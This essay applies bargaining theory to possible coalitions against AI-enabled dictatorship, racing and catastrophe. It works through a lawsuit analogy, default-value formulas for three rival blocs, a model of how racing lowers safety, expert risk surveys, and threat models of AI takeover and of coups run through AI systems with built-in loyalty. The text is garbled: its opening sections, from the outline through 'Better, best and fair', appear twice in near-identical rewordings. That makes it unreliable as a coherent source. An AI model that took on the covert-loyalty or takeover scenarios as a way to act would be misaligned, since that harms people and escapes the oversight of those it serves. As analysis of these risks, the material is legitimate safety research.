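# Compromises that beat the default outcome: a basis for coalitions against AI dictatorship and conflict

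## The argument in outline

Companies and governments are competing to build AI systems that could do most human work, and no binding agreement settles who will control those systems or what everyone else may demand of the people who do. If that continues, plausible results include a dictatorship (lasting control by one person or small group whom nobody else can check), a damaging struggle between rivals, or a catastrophe caused by haste. Several writers have proposed an alternative that requires little goodwill. People who disagree about almost everything could agree on a compromise that most of them prefer to those results, and they would then have a self-interested reason to join a coalition for it.

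*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another for now, but a small lead might grow. The 80,000 Hours career guide *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI systems that do AI research could each speed up work on the next, a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion. The first developer to reach that point could pull far ahead of the others.

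Most people would have no such prospects. Very large projects today need many willing workers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million. This need for their labour gives ordinary people leverage. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that AI able to do all economically valuable work would remove most of that leverage.

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous nonplus (2026), gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future. This is conditional on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arriving this century and doing what its controllers intend. The estimate also relies heavily on the author's gut feeling, so the list of contenders is probably more useful than the number. The two most likely routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic head of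 government who teams up with a leading company. Company leaders acting alone account for only about 8%, mainly because their own governments could detect the attempt in advance.

### Five steps

The argument for a compromise goes like this:

1. Without an agreement, most parties can expect a poor outcome.
2. Some workable compromise would be better for them.
3. They can see that it would be better, and see it early enough to act.
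4. Enough of them act together to bring it about.
5. The agreement holds.

Each step can fail while the others stand. Perhaps power will stay spread out without any special effort. In the 80,000 Hours profile Hadshar takes this possibility seriously: AI capabilities may level off, the feedback loop may fizzle, and the people who hold power now, voters included, will try hard to keep it. There would then be much less to bargain about. Or the prospects could be bad and still leave nothing to trade. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, points out that two parties whose aims exclude each other completely, and who do not mind gambling, gain nothing by dividing what they could compete for. (This assumes that the competition itself costs nothing.)

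People may also fail to recognise a good compromise in time, or they may all recognise it but wait for somebody else to do the work. Even a deal that all sides sign may not hold once one of them no longer needs the others.

The parties do not have to agree on why their prospects are poor. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) provides two examples. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group, expects that superintelligence built with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the fear of an AI takeover is overblown and calls capture and centralised control of AI the biggest danger. Both dislike where things are heading, but that does not mean one arrangement could satisfy both. A single international project under strict control, for example, might reassure Scher and alarm LeCun.

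In late 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, wrote that a good future probably requires the whole industry to depart from the "default path", as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. But Meta is one of the contenders, and a person in Wang's position can fully believe this warning and still have no reason to slow down alone.

Because the argument needs all five steps, it is weaker than any one of them. If each step had an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, the chance that all five succeed would be about 33%. The 80% is only for illustration, since nobody has measured the real probabilities. A one-in-three chance could still be well worth taking if the attempt carried little risk, but that may not be the case. Hadshar warns that if people come to think everyone else is trying to consolidate power, they may try to seize it first.

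### The terms, with a lawsuit as the example

Most of the vocabulary comes from bargaining theory, and a lawsuit can illustrate it. Suppose a homeowner sues a builder for $100,000. Both think the homeowner has a 60% chance of winning, and a trial would cost each of them $15,000.

The trial is their *default outcome*, meaning what they expect to happen if they reach no agreement. This outcome is a set of possible results, each with a probability, and averaging over them gives each party's *default value*. The homeowner's is 0.6 × $100,000 − $15,000 = $45,000. The builder's is a loss of $60,000 + $15,000 = $75,000.

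An agreement is *individually rational* for a party if it gives that party at least its default value. Party *i* should accept a compromise *C* only if *v*ᵢ(*C*) ≥ *d*ᵢ, where *v*ᵢ(*C*) is the compromise's value to that party and *d*ᵢ is the party's default value. So the homeowner should refuse anything under $45,000, and the builder should refuse to pay more than $75,000. Any payment between those figures is better for both than going to trial.

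The $30,000 between the two limits is the *surplus*, what remains to be shared after each party has received its default value. It comes from the legal fees that both sides avoid by settling. Bargaining also costs money, so *Opening Offers and Out-of-Court Settlement* (Guthrie and Korobkin, 1994) defines the joint gain as both sides' trial costs minus the costs of reaching a settlement. If each side here spends $2,000 on negotiation, the surplus drops to $26,000.

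If we count only the two parties to the lawsuit, a settlement at $60,000 is a *Pareto improvement* on the trial, meaning that it leaves at least one party better off and no party worse off. It no longer qualifies if we also count the lawyers, who lose the fees they expected from a trial. An agreement about AI would affect billions of people, and any such agreement would leave some of them worse off. The argument therefore relies on a *large-majority improvement*, which leaves most parties better off than the default, though some may lose.

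The builder should compare the settlement with what will happen if he refuses it. Paying $60,000 leaves him poorer than he was this morning, but he should still agree because he can't go back to that position. Writers on AI do not always use this baseline. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2024 article, the engineer Eric Drexler compares possible futures with the current state of the world, though he adds in a note that whether any realistic future is preferable to the present is "in practice a moot point". The choice of baseline matters most for a party that is winning. A government with a commanding lead in AI could turn down an offer far better than anything it has today, because it expects to do even better without a deal.

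Guthrie (2004), in *Understanding Settlement in Damages (and Beyond)*, estimates that roughly two-thirds of all cases settle. But Guthrie and Korobkin stress that settlement can fail even when the joint gain is large and obvious, because the two sides must still agree on how to divide it. They may also misjudge their prospects. If the homeowner puts her chance of winning at 90% and the builder puts it at 40%, she will accept no less than $75,000 and he will offer no more than $55,000. No settlement looks better than going to court to both of them, even though the trial would waste $30,000.

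Comparing an agreement on AI to the settlement of a lawsuit makes the agreement look easier than it would be. A lawsuit has two sides, who can meet in one room, while an agreement on AI would have far more parties. A court will also enforce a settlement, but the strongest parties to an agreement on AI may not answer to any court.

The philosopher Juha Räikkä uses the word *compromise* for a voluntary agreement in which every side gives something up and the disagreement remains. *Compromises and Fairness* (Räikkä 2024) borrows an example from the philosopher Chiara Lepora, in which two doctors have a dying patient who does not know her diagnosis. One thinks they must tell her, the other thinks the news would harm her, and they agree to talk only to her family. Neither has changed his mind, whereas in a consensus they would have come to share a view. Because a compromise does not require a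 shared view, the argument does not depend on consensus about what sort of future would be good. This matters because nobody has a plausible plan for producing that consensus.

A coalition is the group of parties who act together to bring about the compromise. Its members do not have to like one another or want the same things, and it does not have to include everyone who would benefit.

### Better, best and fair

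The argument requires only that a compromise be better than the default. It does not require that it be fair or the best one available, though people who defend a compromise often conflate these three claims.

In the lawsuit, both sides are better off with any payment in the range than with a trial. The homeowner prefers the highest payment and the builder the lowest, so no figure is best for both. We would need a further standard to call one figure the best, such as giving more to whoever is worse off.

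A compromise can also be unfair and still be better for both sides than the default outcome. Räikkä imagines a team leader and a junior colleague who find eight bottles of champagne on a beach. The leader, a connoisseur, thinks she should have all eight, while her colleague thinks they should take four each. The leader could keep them all, but she does not want her colleague to quit. A passer-by suggests six and two, which gives each of them two fewer than they claimed. Räikkä stipulates that four each would have been the right division, so six and two is unfair, and five and three would be closer to fair. But two bottles are better for the colleague than none, and the leader also benefits if she values keeping her colleague more than two bottles. Räikkä thinks such an agreement is even binding, as long as it does not rest on overt coercion or blatant deception.

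So showing that a proposed compromise on AI is unfair, or that someone can imagine a better one, does not refute it. This makes the argument easier to defend, and I think it should make most readers a little uncomfortable.

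## The argument in outline

Companies and governments are competing to build AI systems that could do most human work, and no binding agreement settles who will control those systems or what everyone else may demand of those who do. If this continues, plausible results include a dictatorship (lasting control by one person or small group whom nobody else can check), a costly struggle between rivals, or a catastrophe caused by haste. Several writers have proposed that people who disagree about almost everything could agree on a compromise that most of them prefer to those results. Joining a coalition for it would then be in their own interest and require little goodwill.

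Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google currently within a few months of one another in AI development. A small lead could grow, however. Hadshar (2025), in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, describes how AI systems that do AI research could each speed up work on the next, a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion. The first developer to reach that point could pull far ahead of the others.

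Most people would have no such prospects. Today, anyone who wants to do something very large needs many willing helpers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and it takes 1.5 million to run Amazon. This need for labour gives ordinary people leverage. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that AI able to do all economically valuable work would remove most of that leverage.

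*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous nonplus (2026), gives a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. This assumes that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives this century and does what its controllers intend. The figure relies heavily on the author's gut estimates, so the list of contenders is probably more useful than the number. The two most likely routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading company. Company leaders acting alone account for only about 8%, mainly because their own governments could notice the attempt in advance.

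### Five steps

The argument for a compromise goes like this:

1. Without an agreement, most parties can expect a poor outcome.
2. Some workable compromise would be better for them.
3. They can see that it would be better, and see it early enough to act.
4. Enough of them act together to bring it about.
5. The agreement holds.

Each step can fail while the others stand. Perhaps power will stay spread out without any special effort. In the 80,000 Hours profile Hadshar takes this possibility seriously: AI capabilities may level off, the feedback loop may fizzle, and the people who hold power now, voters included, will try hard to keep it. There would then be much less to bargain about. Or the prospects could be bad and still leave nothing to trade. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, points out that two parties whose aims exclude each other completely, and who do not mind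 gambling, gain nothing by dividing what they could compete for. (This assumes that the competition itself costs nothing.)

People may also fail to recognise a good compromise in time, or they may all recognise it but wait for somebody else to do the work. A deal that all sides sign may not hold once one of them no longer needs the others.

The parties do not have to agree on why their prospects are poor. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) provides two examples. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group, fears that superintelligence built with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the fear of an AI takeover is overblown and calls capture and centralised control of AI the biggest danger. Both men dislike where things could be heading, but one arrangement might not satisfy both. For example,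 a single international project under strict control might reassure Scher and alarm LeCun.

Recognizing the danger is also not enough to make people act. In late 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, wrote that a good future probably requires the whole industry to depart from the "default path", as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. A chief AI officer at one of the competing companies can believe this warning and still have little reason to slow down alone.

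The argument needs all five steps, so it is less likely to succeed than any one of them. If each step had an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, the chance that all five succeed would be about 33%. (The 80% is only for illustration; nobody has measured the real chances.) A one-in-three chance could still be well worth taking if the attempt carried little risk, but the attempt could backfire. Hadshar warns that if people come to think everyone else is trying to consolidate power, they may try to seize it first.

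### The terms, with a lawsuit as the example

Most of the vocabulary comes from bargaining theory, and a lawsuit can illustrate it. Suppose a homeowner sues a builder for $100,000. Both sides think the homeowner has a 60% chance of winning, and a trial would cost each of them $15,000.

The trial is their *default outcome*, what they expect to happen if they reach no agreement. It is a set of possible results, each with a probability. A party's *default value* is its average over those results, weighted by probability. The homeowner's is 0.6 × $100,000 − $15,000 = $45,000. The builder's is a loss of $60,000 + $15,000 = $75,000.

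Party *i* should accept a compromise *C* only if it is *individually rational*, meaning that its value to that party, *v*ᵢ(*C*), is at least the party's default value, *d*ᵢ. So the homeowner should refuse anything under $45,000, and the builder should refuse to pay more than $75,000. Any payment between those figures is better for both than going to trial.

The $30,000 between the two limits is the *surplus*, the amount left to share after each party has received its default value. It comes from the legal fees that both sides avoid by settling. Negotiating also costs money, so *Opening Offers and Out-of-Court Settlement* (Guthrie and Korobkin, 1994) defines the joint gain as both sides' trial costs minus the costs of reaching a settlement. If each side spends $2,000 on negotiation, the surplus drops to $26,000.

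If only the two litigants count as parties, a settlement at $60,000 is a *Pareto improvement* on the trial, meaning that it leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. It is no longer one if their lawyers also count, because the lawyers lose the trial fees they expected. An agreement about AI would affect billions of people, and somebody will always lose by it. The argument therefore relies on a *large-majority improvement*, which leaves most parties better off than the default, though some may be worse off.

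The builder's choice also shows that a party should compare an offer with what it expects to happen without a deal, rather than with what it has now. He should agree to pay $60,000 even though it leaves him poorer than he was this morning, because he cannot return to that position. In the 2024 article *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler instead compares possible futures with the current state of the world, though he adds in a note that whether any realistic future is preferable to the present is "in practice a moot point". The choice of baseline matters most for a party that is winning. A government with a commanding lead in AI could turn down an offer far better than anything it has today, because it expects to do even better without a deal.

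Roughly two-thirds of all cases settle, according to Guthrie's *Understanding Settlement in Damages (and Beyond)* (2004). But Guthrie and Korobkin stress that settlement can fail even when the joint gain is large and obvious, because the two sides must still agree on how to divide it. They may also misjudge their chances in court. If the homeowner puts her chance of winning at 90% and the builder puts it at 40%, she will hold out for $75,000 and he will offer no more than $55,000. They then cannot find a figure that both prefer to a trial, even though the trial would waste $30,000.

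The lawsuit is an easy case because it has only two sides, who can sit in one room, and a court will enforce whatever they sign. An agreement on AI would have far more parties, and the strongest of them may not answer to any court.

The terms *compromise* and *coalition* still need defining. In *Compromises and Fairness*, the philosopher Juha Räikkä (2024) uses *compromise* to mean a voluntary agreement in which the sides each give something up and still disagree. He borrows an example from the philosopher Chiara Lepora, in which two doctors have a dying patient who does not know her diagnosis. One thinks they must tell her, the other thinks the news would harm her, and they agree to talk only to her family. Neither has changed his mind, whereas in a consensus they would have come to share a view. The argument therefore does not require consensus about what sort of future would be good, and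 no such consensus is in sight.

A coalition is the group of parties who act together to bring about the compromise. Its members need not like one another or want the same things, and it need not include everyone who would benefit.

### Better, best and fair

The argument requires only that a compromise be better than the default. People who defend a compromise often conflate this claim with the claims that it is the best one available and that it is fair.

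In the lawsuit, both sides prefer any payment in the range to a trial. The homeowner wants the top of the range and the builder wants the bottom, so no figure is best for both. Calling one figure the best requires a further standard, such as giving more to whoever is worse off.

A compromise can also beat the default and still be unfair. Räikkä imagines a team leader and a junior colleague who find eight bottles of champagne on a shore. The leader, a connoisseur, thinks she should have all eight, while her colleague thinks they should take four each. The leader could keep all eight, but she does not want her colleague to quit. A passer-by suggests six for the leader and two for the colleague, which gives each of them two fewer than she claimed. Räikkä stipulates that four each would have been the right division, so six and two is an unfair distribution, and five and three would be closer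 to fair. Six and two is still better for the colleague than nothing, and it is better for the leader if keeping her colleague is worth more to her than two bottles. In Räikkä's view, even an unfair compromise binds the people who make it, as long as it does not rest on overt coercion or blatant deception.

The case for a compromise on AI is that it beats the default outcome, so a critic does not refute it by showing that the compromise is unfair or that a better one is imaginable. This makes the argument easier to defend but also easier to abuse, because the worse the default looks, the more deals pass the test. If the forecast is grim enough, joint rule by the heads of five AI companies would count as an improvement for nearly everybody, so whoever persuades the others of that forecast has a lot of influence over which deal they choose. A party that knows how well it would do by default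 can tell which offers to refuse, but it still has good reason to look for a better deal than the first acceptable one.

### Where the idea comes from

In his July 2013 essay, Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, argued that if groups with rival values are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence and the winner takes everything, a negotiated division often serves both sides better than the race. He credits much of the thinking to Carl Shulman and notes that the political scientist James Fearon had made a similar observation about war. In the talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, which has the same title as his later article, Drexler (2018) started instead from abundance, arguing that if AI expands resources enormously, grabbing all of them adds little and risks a great deal. He also put more weight on preparation, arguing that before events forced a decision,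 people would need to have draft agreements ready and know that everyone else knew about them.

In 2023 the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, applied the idea to decision-makers. He argued, in Kolly and Segerie's *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, that they would more readily join a coalition to build safer AI if they had a good account of how its governance would leave everyone better off than the race would, provided they believed that even the winner of the race runs a real risk of catastrophe. Hadshar's 2025 version of the argument is the broadest. She holds that preventing extreme power concentration is in "almost everyone's interests", including those of most of the powerful, though she doubts that people will remain able to see this and act on it. She includes the powerful because most of them would lose out to a rival. That reason is weakest for the front-runner, the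 party most likely to win control if there is no agreement.

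## What each party can expect without an agreement

Even a front-runner can lose, so before it turns down a compromise it needs an estimate of its default value. That estimate has to cover the party's chance of winning, its chance of living under each possible rival, the chance of a catastrophe that ruins everyone, and the cost of the struggle. For party *i*:

*d*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ*W*ᵢ + Σⱼ *p*ⱼ*R*ᵢⱼ + *qK*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ

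Here *p*ᵢ is party *i*'s chance of winning and *W*ᵢ is what winning would be worth to it. The sum runs over the party's rivals, where *p*ⱼ is the chance that rival *j* wins and *R*ᵢⱼ is what living under that rival would be worth to party *i*. The chance of catastrophe is *q*, its worth to the party is *K*ᵢ, and *c*ᵢ is what the party spends or loses in the struggle, like the legal fees in the lawsuit.

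### Three blocs

Suppose three hypothetical blocs are racing to control superintelligence. Bloc A wins with probability 0.40, B with 0.25 and C with 0.15, and the probability of catastrophe is 0.20. Each bloc values winning at 100, living under another's rule at 10, and catastrophe at 0. For simplicity, assume the struggle itself causes no losses.

| | Chance of winning | Chance of living under another's rule | Default value |
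|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 40 + 4 = 44 |
| Bloc B | 0.25 | 0.55 | 25 + 5.5 = 30.5 |
| Bloc C | 0.15 | 0.65 | 15 + 6.5 = 21.5 |
| People with no chance of winning | 0 | 0.80 | 0 + 8 = 8 |

The numbers measure preferences between gambles. A value of 10 for living under another's rule means a party would be indifferent between that life and a gamble with a 10% chance of winning and a 90% chance of catastrophe. Each party has its own scale, so A's 44 and C's 21.5 do not mean that A would be twice as happy as C.

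The last row probably includes most of humanity, even most citizens of A. Citizens don't count as winners here if they have no say over what bloc A does with its victory.

In this example, each percentage point of winning probability that a bloc takes from its rivals is worth 0.9 to it. Suppose the bloc can gain that point with a shortcut that also makes catastrophe more likely. If the extra risk lowers every bloc's chance of winning in proportion, A still benefits as long as the shortcut raises the probability of catastrophe by less than about 1.6 percentage points. C can tolerate about 3.3 points because it has less to lose. People with no chance of winning gain nothing and bear the same added risk.

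### How racing raises the chance of catastrophe

The 0.20 depends on how the blocs behave, although the example treats it as fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

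A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is the teams' enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the three-bloc example, life under a rival is worth a tenth as much as winning, so *e* is 0.9.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can gain by changing its own safety level alone. Take the case in which nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. (They think this is close to the real situation, since developers know their resources but not how hard the problem is.) If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. Against this, the team has made its own AI riskier by ε, which matters in the 1/*n* of cases where it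 would have won anyway. The two effects balance when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, so each team settles on *s* = µ/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore

1 − µ/(*en*),

or zero if µ is at least *en*.

With two teams, µ = 1 and full enmity, each team drops to half safety and the chance of disaster is 50%. Neither team benefits, because both cut their precautions equally and each still wins the race half the time, as it would have if both had stayed fully safe.

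The next table applies the paper's formulas to µ = 1. Its last three columns give the chance of disaster under different assumptions about what the teams know.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

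Lower enmity always reduces the danger, and having fewer teams usually does. But when each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

More surprisingly, ignorance in this model is never more dangerous than knowledge, and it is usually safer. When all the teams know each other's positions, the leader's precautions depend on its lead over the second team. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to calm a race through openness. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can interfere with the trust that an agreement needs.

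We can apply the no-information formula to the three blocs if we treat them as equally matched. With an enmity of 0.9, a 20% risk implies µ = 2.16. A fourth bloc would then raise the risk to 40%, while a merger of two of the three would reduce it to zero. The risk would also fall to zero if each bloc could count on a life worth 28 under a rival, instead of 10, because no bloc would then gain by cutting its precautions. A credible promise of decent treatment could therefore raise the value of living under a rival and lower the chance of catastrophe.

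Those zeros are unrealistically low, and the direction of the effects is more believable than their size. The model assumes that a fully careful team never causes a disaster, whereas Scher worries that nobody can build superintelligence safely with current methods, however careful they are. The model also has teams choose their safety level only once and doesn't let governments interfere.

### Estimates of catastrophe and takeover

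Nobody can calculate the true value of *q* from a model, so people ask experts. The largest recent survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group, which collected answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues and included 1,580 of them in its analysis. Asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, they gave a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. About a quarter gave at least 25%.

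A year earlier, the median answer to that question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The newer survey had a response rate of about 10%, and it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies because those companies now publish less.

People who work on these dangers give higher estimates. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, 59 attendees of a February 2026 meeting on existential risk estimated the chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Commenters objected that the organisers had invited people who largely shared an outlook, and the write-up acknowledges that people in this field have already concluded that the risks deserve attention.

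The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was much less worried, at least about mass death. In May and June 2026, experts surveyed for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The second condition is closer to the race in the example.

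Individual estimates in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from under 0.01% for LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He also said that nobody knows how to estimate the probability (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

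These people were not all estimating the same thing. Several of the safety leaders noted that permanent disempowerment need not be terrible if human values survive it. In the comments on that survey, Buck puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agrees with Ryan Greenblatt's guess that such a takeover would kill about half of the people now alive, on average, and would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time. A party that accepts those guesses might value catastrophe at more than 0 because many people would survive, or at less than 0 if the AI treated the survivors badly.

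Another problem is that *q* should be the chance of catastrophe *if no agreement is reached*, but most of these respondents estimated the overall chance, which takes into account whatever governments might do. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI release on safety grounds by 2030. If agreements reduce the danger, the overall estimates are too low to use as *q*.

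*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, with the experts seeing one another's reasoning between rounds. They judged 24 kinds of risk under "business as usual" and again on the assumption that organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. They gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 under business as usual, but only five with the extra efforts. This suggests that the experts think the default can be improved a good deal. But their threshold for catastrophe was low enough to include $100 billion in losses or a collapse of democratic norms, so we can infer little about extinction from the 10% figures.

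Power centralisation was one of the five risks that stayed above 10%. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 23.5% of the experts named it among their top three concerns, second only to weapons and cyberattacks. But the category also covers an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so it is much broader than dictatorship.

There are fewer estimates of actual takeover by people. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040, compared with two today (China and Russia). If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance of four or more. That would be a serious loss of democracy, but several governments would still be able to check one another. The 23% chance that nonplus gives for control by fewer than 25 people is closer to an estimate of takeover.

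The three-bloc example is much more pessimistic on this point. It gives catastrophe a 20% chance and assumes that someone takes control in the other 80% of cases. This simplifies the arithmetic, but anyone who expects power to stay spread out would need to add a term for that outcome.

### How bad would it be to live under the winner?

The value of 10 for living under another's rule is even harder to defend than the 0.20. It depends first on whether the winner would be accountable to anyone, as one might hope a democratic winner would be.

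A strong argument against this hope is that superintelligence could upset the balance liberal democracy relies on, in which no official can defy all the others. Suppose the head of a national superintelligence project refuses an order from the legislature. Today the government could send soldiers. If the project's AI could defeat those soldiers, the government could not enforce its order, and the rule of law would last only as long as the head of the project allowed it. On this view, the nationality of the first project matters less than people think, because a democracy that wins the race may not stay a democracy.

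The philosopher William MacAskill similarly writes in *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* that superintelligence "structurally leads to concentration of power". Besides the loss of workers' leverage, he points out that whoever can pay for the most computing gets the best thinking, and that an entire military could in principle be loyal to one person. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) adds that the leaders of AI projects could secretly build in such loyalty, making a coup possible even in an established democracy.

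The argument could fail in two ways. AI might improve slowly, with access so widespread that no new system could overpower everyone who has the previous one. Or developers might train AI systems to refuse any order to break the constitution. The second is risky because a system that nobody can redirect on this point also can't be corrected if its training went wrong.

Suppose neither works and someone gains lasting control. The pessimistic case, which 80,000 Hours makes, is that people willing to seize power will often have other bad traits, and that even well-meaning rulers would have no reason to keep serving everyone else once their position was secure. Its example of unchecked power is the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians in four years. The Khmer Rouge fell, but a ruler with superintelligence might stay in power, because strikes and uprisings achieve nothing if machines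 do all the work and all the fighting. A government run by AI could also keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator's death.

The forum post *AI-enabled coups* suggests that one person ruling the world might be worse than an AI takeover. On the scale used here, where catastrophe is 0, living under another's rule would then have a negative value.

An optimist can reply that this evidence comes from insecure rulers. Dictators jail critics because critics can bring them down. They exploit their subjects because they need the income, and some of their worst famines happened because officials were afraid to report the truth. A ruler who could never lose power, with limitless wealth and a truthful AI adviser, would have none of these reasons for cruelty. Making everyone rich would cost such a person almost nothing. They would also have a very long time to hear objections and change their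 mind.

80,000 Hours accepts parts of the optimist's argument, including the material abundance and the weaker motive for repression, but does not find it especially convincing. Spite and fanaticism would remain, and the argument applies only to rulers who are already secure. Before then, the prospect of total victory would make rivals more willing to take risks.

Even a kind ruler might waste most of what the future could offer. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* explains that MacAskill and his co-author Moorhouse think it unlikely that most people will come to hold correct moral views and act on them. A lone ruler would therefore probably be mistaken about something important. If power is spread out, a minority with better views can trade with everybody else. For example, people who care most about protecting wild places on Earth could give up their claims in space to people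 who most want to settle it, and both groups would get most of what they want. A single ruler has nobody to trade with, so the ruler's mistakes would last.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that this requires an oddly specific situation, in which only some people have correct views and those people also have significant power. This is a fair objection to predicting that moral trade will happen, but it does less to weaken the comparison with dictatorship, under which such trade is even less likely. Spreading power out also does not guarantee good judgement, since competing factions could use AI to persuade instead of to learn.

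This dispute is partly about what a person wants. Somebody who mainly hopes for safety and comfort could reasonably value life under a benign ruler at 50 or more. Somebody devoted to a religion or political cause that the ruler might suppress could value it below 0. Since no single value is correct for everyone, and the same person may find one possible ruler tolerable and another unbearable, each party in the formula has its own *R*ᵢⱼ for each rival.

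### How far the default values move

The next table changes one assumption at a time. When the chance of catastrophe changes, the three blocs keep their relative chances of winning. The last row assumes that power stays spread out in half of the cases without a catastrophe, and that this outcome is worth 40 to everyone.

| Assumption | A | B | C | No chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 44 | 30.5 | 21.5 | 8 |
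| Catastrophe 2% | 53.9 | 37.4 | 26.3 | 9.8 |
| Catastrophe 50% | 27.5 | 19.1 | 13.4 | 5 |
| Another's rule worth 50 | 60 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 40 |
| Another's rule worth −20 | 32 | 14 | 2 | −16 |
| Power often stays spread out | 38 | 31.3 | 26.8 | 20 |

A higher chance of catastrophe reduces every default value by the same proportion, so the front-runner loses the most points. When the chance rises from 20% to 50%, A loses 16.5 points and people with no chance of winning lose 3.

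By contrast, the value of living under another's rule matters most to those least likely to become dictator. If it falls from 10 to −20, A loses 12 points, C loses 19.5 and people with no chance of winning lose 24. If a kind ruler made that life worth 50, people with no chance of winning would do nearly as well by default as C, and would have much less reason to join a coalition.

The last row partly explains the front-runner's reluctance. With these numbers, everyone except A is better off in a world where power often stays spread out.

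Each party will value the default using its own beliefs. If A thinks the chance of catastrophe is 2% and C thinks it is 50%, A values the default at 53.9 and C at 13.4, and they will disagree about how large a concession an offer is. These beliefs also affect the share each bloc would accept, and they let a party that can make the default worse for others use that as a threat.

Forty of A's 44 points come from the chance that it wins. Warnings about life under a rival can therefore lower its total by at most four points, unless that life would be worse than a catastrophe. To persuade A that its prospects are poor, others would have to convince it that its chance of winning is lower than it thinks, or that the race is likely to end in a catastrophe.

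## When a guaranteed share beats a chance of winning everything

Since A's default value comes mostly from its chance of winning, a compromise has to offer something in place of that chance. This is usually a guaranteed share of control, such as a share of the world's computing power, of votes in a joint government, or of territory and resources. A party's *minimum acceptable share* is the smallest share it would accept instead of the default outcome. If the blocs' minimum shares add up to less than 100%, the remainder is surplus. If they add up to more, no division can satisfy all of them.

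Suppose a share *s* of control is worth 10 + 90*s* to any bloc. Having no share is worth 10, the same as living under another's rule, and full control is worth 100. Suppose also that the agreement does nothing for safety, so the chance of catastrophe stays at 0.20. Bloc A will accept a share only if 0.8 × (10 + 90*s*) is at least 44, which is what the default is worth to it, so it needs at least 50%. By the same calculation, B needs at least 31.25% and C at least 18.75%.

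These add up to 100%, so there is no surplus. This is because A wins half of the races that don't end in catastrophe (0.40 out of 0.80), and the agreement guarantees it half of control. If worth rises in proportion to the share, A has no reason to prefer one to the other. The same is true of B and C.

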